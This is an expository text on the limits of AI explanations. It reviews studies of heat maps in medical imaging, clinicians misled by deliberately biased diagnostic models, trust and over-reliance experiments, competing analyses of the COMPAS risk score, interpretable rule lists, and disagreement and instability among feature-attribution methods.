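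For one detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map did better than random noise. For a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat random noise on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. Kuturin and colleagues stress that even a map that beats all three controls has passed only one test, which used one way of filling the deleted area.

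### X-rays without lungs

Researchers can also test whether a network needs part of an image by removing that part, without drawing a heat map. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. They trained networks to recognise five conditions from full images, images with the lungs blacked out and images showing only the lungs.

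Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. A radiology resident who examined 35 cases of disease with the lungs removed from the images identified only two.

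Some of the evidence outside the lungs is medically relevant. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and effusion can show at the edges of the lungs. This explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, which is a disease of the lungs. The networks trained on full images also did much worse on X-rays from another dataset, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72, as expected if they relied partly on peculiarities of PadChest.

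Sourget and colleagues then drew SHAP heat maps. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart and a pacemaker, which often accompanies the condition but doesn't cause it. A person can recognise that shortcut. When the lungs were missing from the image, the maps highlighted places at its edge for no apparent reason. A heat map might not reveal a shortcut such as the faint noise of a particular scanner, which would be spread over the whole image.

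Networks detected glaucoma in eye scans with an AUC of 0.78 from the optic disc alone and performed close to chance without it, so at first they seemed to use the right region. Doctors look at how much of the disc is taken up by the cup, its central hollow. The size of the disc is not a sign of glaucoma. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the network trained on discs perfectly separated the images with glaucoma from those without. A heat map over the disc could look equally sound to a doctor whether the network had used the cup or only the size of the disc.

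## Clinicians shown a biased diagnostic model

A heat map over the wrong part of an X-ray ought to warn a doctor not to rely on the model's diagnosis. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Their median age was 34.

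Each clinician worked through nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) had caused the problem. Accuracy was the share of these three judgements per patient that were correct.

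The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such models highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in older patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic open to review so that clinicians could check the reasoning behind a prediction.

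| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | baseline | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The biased predictions led each clinician to make about one extra mistake in the nine judgements on those three patients. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that most of the decline was in specificity, here the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly judged to be absent. Most of the extra mistakes therefore came from accepting the model's false alarms.

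Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the improvement was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is compatible with anything from slight harm to recovering more than half of the loss. There is clearer evidence that heat maps did not recover all of it, since clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI.

### Why the heat maps did not help

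Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

Clinicians may not have known how to interpret the maps. A map can show where a bone is highlighted, but the viewer still has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. The students who noticed the snow behind the huskies had an easier task. They had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart, whereas Jabbour and colleagues asked their participants about a patient.

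The X-ray was also only one part of each vignette. A clinician who already thought pneumonia was likely based on the symptoms and laboratory results might have seen a strange heat map as a defect in the picture and kept the diagnosis.

Some clinicians may hardly have looked at the explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. The doctors did not pay more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026).

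Specialists in reading images might have understood the heat maps better than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' online survey. But Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions either. The researchers in that experiment designed the explanations by hand, so errors in a method such as Grad-CAM can't account for the result.

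### Satisfaction and trust

An explanation can satisfy people, make them trust the model, help them predict what it will do, or lead them to better decisions. Improving one of these outcomes may not improve the others. Researchers measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires. They test whether people can predict the model by asking them to guess its outputs, and they assess decisions by comparing people's answers with the correct ones.

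Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome.

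The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That may be a good reason to explain a ruling, but the experiment did not test whether people could tell a sound ruling from an unsound one. If the AI had made a mistake, it would be harder to correct if people were less inclined to appeal.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, notes that some explanations may increase trust in particular contexts but not in all. In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, and 24 of them reported an increase. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians followed wrong predictions. Two of those six reported an improvement and two reported harm.

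Much of this evidence is weak. The median study in the review had ten participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. Self-reports can also mislead. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of explanation, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

### Predicting a model that people can see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people can predict a simple model's output and catch its errors when they can see how it works. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model similar to the bank's scorecard. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its output. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms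 and the floor area. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the main difference was in what people saw.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. The simulation error is |m − uₘ|, where m is the model's prediction and uₘ is the participant's guess. The error was smallest for people who saw the weights of the two-feature model. It was largest for people who saw all eight weights of the more complex model, who did worse than people who saw none of those weights.

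Participants then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. Few buyers would pay that much for them. People who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

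Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The experiment also measured weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. On this measure, too, people followed the simple visible model no more than the complex hidden one.

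The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the suspicion directly. Some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. Visible weights can still help someone looking for errors. The researchers used them to invent an apartment that the model would overprice.

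People can also read an explanation correctly and then infer too much from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. For example, some judged how important a feature was from a curve showing how the score would change with that feature.

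Showing more explanations on a dashboard did not reliably correct these mistakes, so Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot. It first pointed out what the current explanation could not show, then offered one that could answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study tested how well people understood the explanations and did not measure whether they made better decisions.

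### Better decisions or only more agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured decisions directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They noticed that in earlier studies with positive results, including the one on Prescience, people would have done even better by copying the AI. Their own study therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

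Their experiments involved 1,626 people and three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a US law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, the comparison missing from the Prescience study. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments.

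On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

In the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If highlights raised people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those 42 reviews and lowered it by 10 points on the other 8, people would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.80, so their average accuracy would barely change.

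Book reviews were an exception, where the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing its obvious mistakes.

On beer reviews, people liked the explanations written by a researcher best. Of those who saw them, 70% called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the explanations did not make their answers significantly more accurate. Some participants said the highlights helped them read faster, though the experiment did not test this.

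The participants were online workers doing everyday tasks, and they learned after each question whether they had been right. Doctors often get such feedback much later or not at all, so the numbers may not apply to hospitals.

Researchers often count accepting any wrong answer from an AI as over-reliance. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, objects in a blog post and its comments that a person may accept the answer because the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If a clinician is right 73% of the time and a model 85%, and the clinician cannot tell which cases the model gets wrong, accepting every prediction is sensible. This measure would still count 15% of the cases as over-reliance.

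Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem in their main result by measuring accuracy over all questions, whether the model's predictions were right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues showed two groups of clinicians the same biased predictions but gave only one group heat maps to reveal the bias. Comparing the groups shows how little the heat maps improved decisions, whether or not it was reasonable for clinicians to trust the model.

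*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people's greater sense of understanding, higher trust and belief that the explanations were useful partly accounted for the increase in over-reliance when they were given explanations. People who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions with the AI. These are correlations, so they don't prove that teaching people about the features would improve their decisions.

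### Neurosurgeons and insulin doses

In a study covered in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The heat map's gain of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing the heat maps were wrong.

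Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of 34 studies (68%) as showing a positive effect on decisions. They cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example, though most of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. The 68% figure therefore overstates how often explanations themselves improved decisions.

Results from working hospitals also differ. In one emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when shown an accurate model's predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays. A study at three other centres reported significantly better diagnoses with a model whose predictions were explained. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

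In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with a dose suggested by a neural network, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The explanation listed the contributions of single features and pairs of features, calculated with an extension of Shapley values.

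| Help available | Average difference from experts' dose (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Suggested dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Suggested dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained system than with no help, mainly those with one to three years of experience. Adding the explanation to the suggested dose improved accuracy further, but not significantly. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone also saw the explanation last, so repeated work on the same cases may have improved their accuracy.

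For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially for the less experienced clinicians. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may have come from doctors sensibly becoming less confident when an explanation looked wrong.

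The normal explanations had a different weakness. He and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the explanation method until three specialists agreed that its results made medical sense. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a smaller insulin dose. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose, and the adjusted one showed it raising the dose. The adjustment changed the explanation but not the network. If the network really had lowered the dose for that reason, a doctor would now see a plausible explanation instead of a sign of error.

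### Similar cases and opposing evidence

The more encouraging results in medical imaging come from explanations that give doctors something to compare. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, ten clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw the usual single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right.

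Explanations in medical terms also did well in a comparison of two studies. In one, ten radiologists looking for prostate lesions on MRI scans found heat maps and similar attributions hard to understand and of no clinical use. In the other, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on medical concepts for the same kind of scan, and they scored the lesions more accurately. The studies also differed in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

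The largest experiment on explanation types in the review had 118 participants, who saw LIME, another attribution method, or counterfactual explanations (altered images). The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about diagnosis.

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing cases or arguments makes doctors think through the alternatives, whereas a heat map lets them look passively at the highlighted area. This is plausible, but the two supporting studies in which diagnoses improved had only 16 and 10 participants. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach with about 100 people per condition, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers. When the AI was unsure, people became less likely to agree with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

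## The COMPAS risk score and its competing explanations

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Unlike the researchers in the medical experiments above, outsiders who study COMPAS can't run the model they are trying to explain. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records. Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, named some of the factors, including education and employment, but kept the calculation secret.

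COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Several groups have tried to infer from the county's scores what determines them, and their explanations conflict.

### ProPublica's surrogate

One of the two kinds of analysis in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares defendants' scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who reoffended, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

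In the other analysis, ProPublica fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression trained on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would give someone a medium or high score. Its features were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Being black added 0.477 to the log-odds of such a score, being under 25 added 1.308, and each prior offence added 0.269.

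From this surrogate, ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. The figure matches the surrogate's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His log-odds of a higher score are −1.526 (a probability of 17.9%) if he is white and −1.049 (25.9%) if he is black, so the probability is 1.45 times as high for the black defendant. With five prior offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.3%, and the ratio falls to 1.26.

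### What the age groups left out

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that this surrogate misdescribed the role of age and therefore of race. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the raw score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line, since they belong to people with the least risky answers to everything else, but in the Broward data they formed a curve.

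Rudin and colleagues estimated that the violence score falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, by 0.070 points a year from then until about 35, and more slowly after that. An 18-year-old would therefore score about 0.92 points higher than an otherwise identical 24-year-old, whereas ProPublica's surrogate puts both in the same under-25 age group.

A surrogate model that groups ages coarsely can show an effect of race that the original score does not have. Suppose that a score depends only on age, and that 18-year-olds get 8 and 24-year-olds get 4. If three quarters of the young black defendants are 18 and the rest are 24, their average is 7. If the proportions are reversed for young white defendants, their average is 5. A surrogate whose only inputs are race and whether a defendant is under 25 can only attribute the 2-point difference to race.

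In the Broward data, race was correlated with both age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS score and trained models to predict the remainder. Adding race as a feature hardly improved the predictions. The typical error of their random forest model fell from 0.533 to 0.524 for the general score and from 0.460 to 0.447 for the violence score. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

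This is a good reason not to read ProPublica's race coefficient as a fact about COMPAS, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial proxies (features that stand in for race). Rudin and colleagues didn't have defendants' answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, including one about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. They acknowledge that they could not verify their hypotheses. ProPublica's comparison of error rates is also unaffected, because it doesn't use the surrogate. Rudin and colleagues respond to that comparison by showing that a model using only age would be just as unfair by the same measure.

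Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's description of the score was informal and that every agency using COMPAS can see its full logic. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) answers that the guide prints an equation and that the agencies' access does not extend to defendants. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges. After switching to arrests, the researchers found clearer signs that the score used criminal history, which they had earlier thought mattered little. Northpointe could have settled both disputes by publishing the formula.

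### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences, she writes, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, contrary to the common belief that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in predictive performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led her team to correct errors in the data.

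Rudin objects that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and even where the two agree, they may use different features. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

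This objection is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. A statement about one case, such as "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan", can be exactly true without reproducing the model. But a judge may need more than one true statement. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current offence into account, and many judges may not know this. Judges need to see what went into a score to know how far to adjust it for facts it leaves out.

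Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the 2020 article, describes how a Mr Rodríguez lost his chance of parole because of such an error. A defendant can check a few facts far more easily than 130, provided the court reveals which facts it used.

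Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require vendors to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She expects companies to resist, since few customers would pay for a model that fits on an index card. COMPAS may be quite simple. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if Northpointe published it, and the company has described it as a logistic regression with a few transformed features.

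### Three rules instead of 137 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced an interpretable model for the same task. Their program, CORELS, learned this list from the Broward data to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
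3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences does not fit the first rule but fits the second, so the prediction is yes, and those two facts are the complete explanation. She can also see from the rules that the prediction would be no if she were 24 or had only one prior offence.

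CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates the best result any continuation of an unfinished list could achieve, and discards all its continuations if it has already found a better list. When nothing remains to check, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better on the training data.

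By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65.4%, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. The more widely quoted figure of 61% is the share of people with medium or high scores who did reoffend. Angelino and colleagues describe their rule lists as about as accurate as COMPAS, which would put them at around 65% too. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54.9% of the time. Neither model is very accurate, but COMPAS's secrecy and long questionnaire seem to have added little or nothing to its accuracy.

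The list also has a visible flaw. Its prediction for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences changes from "no" to "yes" on her 21st birthday, although the risk of reoffending generally falls with age. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend a nearly identical list for use in court, but present it as a model that people can criticise because they can see its rules. Readers may still miss such flaws, as participants did in the apartment-price experiments.

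### Other domains and hidden proxies

The Broward result doesn't settle the question for fields where complex models clearly predict better. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, points to scientific uses such as predicting protein structure. He also compares models with human experts, whom people trust for their track record even though experts often reconstruct their reasons afterward. He argues that an approximate explanation is justified if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. For example, a feature attribution might suggest a biological mechanism that a laboratory can investigate.

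Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Oh limits his defence to scientific models that researchers can access, which excludes COMPAS. His standard would also be hard to meet in court, where nobody can run an experiment to check why one defendant got a high score. An expert's explanations can be wrong even if a good record justifies relying on the expert's predictions.

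Another reply is that readable rules can still contain proxies for race. The rule list never mentions race, but it uses age and prior offences, which are both correlated with race in the Broward data. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, the third rule will carry that difference into the predictions. Publishing the list doesn't remove the problem, but it lets a defence lawyer see which rule to challenge. Post hoc explanations give weaker protection, because someone can build a discriminatory model whose explanations make it look fair, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

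### Six methods and one defendant

Even with full access to a model that was not built to deceive, different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

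The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations. Here is an invented example with k = 4, where the signs show whether a feature raised or lowered a defendant's predicted risk:

| Position | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Prior offences (+) |
| 2 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Time in jail (+) | Sex (+) |
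| 4 | Type of charge (+) | Time in jail (+) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Prior offences and age have the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Prior offences and time in jail have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only prior offences match in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25.

The other two measures cover any features the user chooses. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations. For prior offences, age and time in jail, that share is 1, even though the defendant's age raised the risk in only one of the explanations.

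Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four datasets, which covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The models trained on the COMPAS data predict COMPAS's own risk groups from seven features, so the explanations describe models that imitate COMPAS rather than COMPAS itself.

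For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater for the loan data, which had 20 features, and greater still for the news articles. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

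Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The first pair measures how small changes in the input affect the output, while the second pair estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. Two methods from different pairs can therefore disagree without either being wrong, but a user who wants to know "the most important feature" has to choose between them.

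To see how people choose between explanations, the researchers showed pairs of them for the COMPAS network to 25 students, researchers and engineers. Participants saw at least some disagreement between the two in 96% of cases. In those cases, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time when each was offered. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

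In another 32% of the reasons, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a network relied on race, a person who expected it to use prior offences might reject the one explanation that revealed the problem.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. Users then have less need to choose between explanations, but methods that agree can still both be wrong.

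### Two nearly identical features

Explanations can also change when the method stays the same and someone retrains the model. Suppose that a court's data include prior arrests and prior charges, and that the two numbers are almost always equal. Two training runs might produce these models:

- Model A: risk = 0.9 × arrests + 0.1 × charges
- Model B: risk = 0.1 × arrests + 0.9 × charges

A defendant has five arrests and five charges, while the average defendant has two of each. Both models give the defendant a risk of 5, which is 3 above the average. In model A, arrests contribute 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7 of that difference and charges contribute 0.3. In model B, arrests contribute 0.3 and charges 2.7. The main reason given for the defendant's high score would therefore depend on which training run the court happened to use.

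*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete in a case like this. A faithful ranking reflects how the model uses its features, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one has no ties. A faithful and complete ranking must put arrests first for model A and charges first for model B, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it either misdescribes one of them or ties the two features.

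The theorem concerns rankings of importance over a whole dataset, but the example shows that the ranking for one defendant can also be unstable. When two features are interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank higher after retraining. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The paper's credit example uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs, each could rank as the main factor under SHAP about half the time.

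The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1%. In the example, arrests and charges would then contribute about 1.5 each. These averages fairly summarize what the data support, but they describe neither model A nor model B, one of which produced the defendant's score. If the court instead used the average of all the models' scores, the averaged attributions would explain that score, because the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. The court could also report one joint contribution for "criminal record", as Prescience did for related measurements. That contribution is 3 in both models.

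### Equally good models of different types

Retraining usually keeps the type of model the same, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared different types, including linear models and models built from decision trees, on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant high risk, but the tree-based model's rating was explained mainly by prior convictions and the linear model's by age.

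The paper traces the difference to interactions between features. In a linear model, the contribution of prior convictions depends only on their number, but a tree-based model can give the same convictions more weight for a young defendant than for an older one. Thackshanaramana proves that if the real process contains such an interaction, the gap between the two types of model does not disappear with more data.

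"The same predictions" here means the same yes-or-no answers. One model can answer "high risk" with a score of 0.55 and another with a score of 0.95, and the two may also differ on people outside the dataset. SHAP depends only on a model's outputs and the baseline, so two models with the same score for every possible input would get identical attributions. SHAP may therefore have described both models correctly even though their attributions disagree. The disagreement does show that a developer who chooses between two equally accurate models may also be choosing the reason that a defendant hears.

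### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Two of Krishna and colleagues' participants suggested measuring faithfulness, but this doesn't always settle which explanation to trust. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the features named in the explanation remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. Infidelity is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the score changes when the input changes.

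The nearly identical features can illustrate how the first two conflict. Suppose a model's risk score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the record shows prior arrests, prior charges, or both, and rises by 0.2 if the defendant is young. A young defendant with both arrests and charges scores 0.9. One explanation includes only the arrests, and another includes only the defendant's age.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
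|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The arrests rank higher on sufficiency because they account for most of the score on their own, but age ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing the arrests does not change the score while the charges remain. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because "accurately reflects the model" does not specify which altered inputs to compare.

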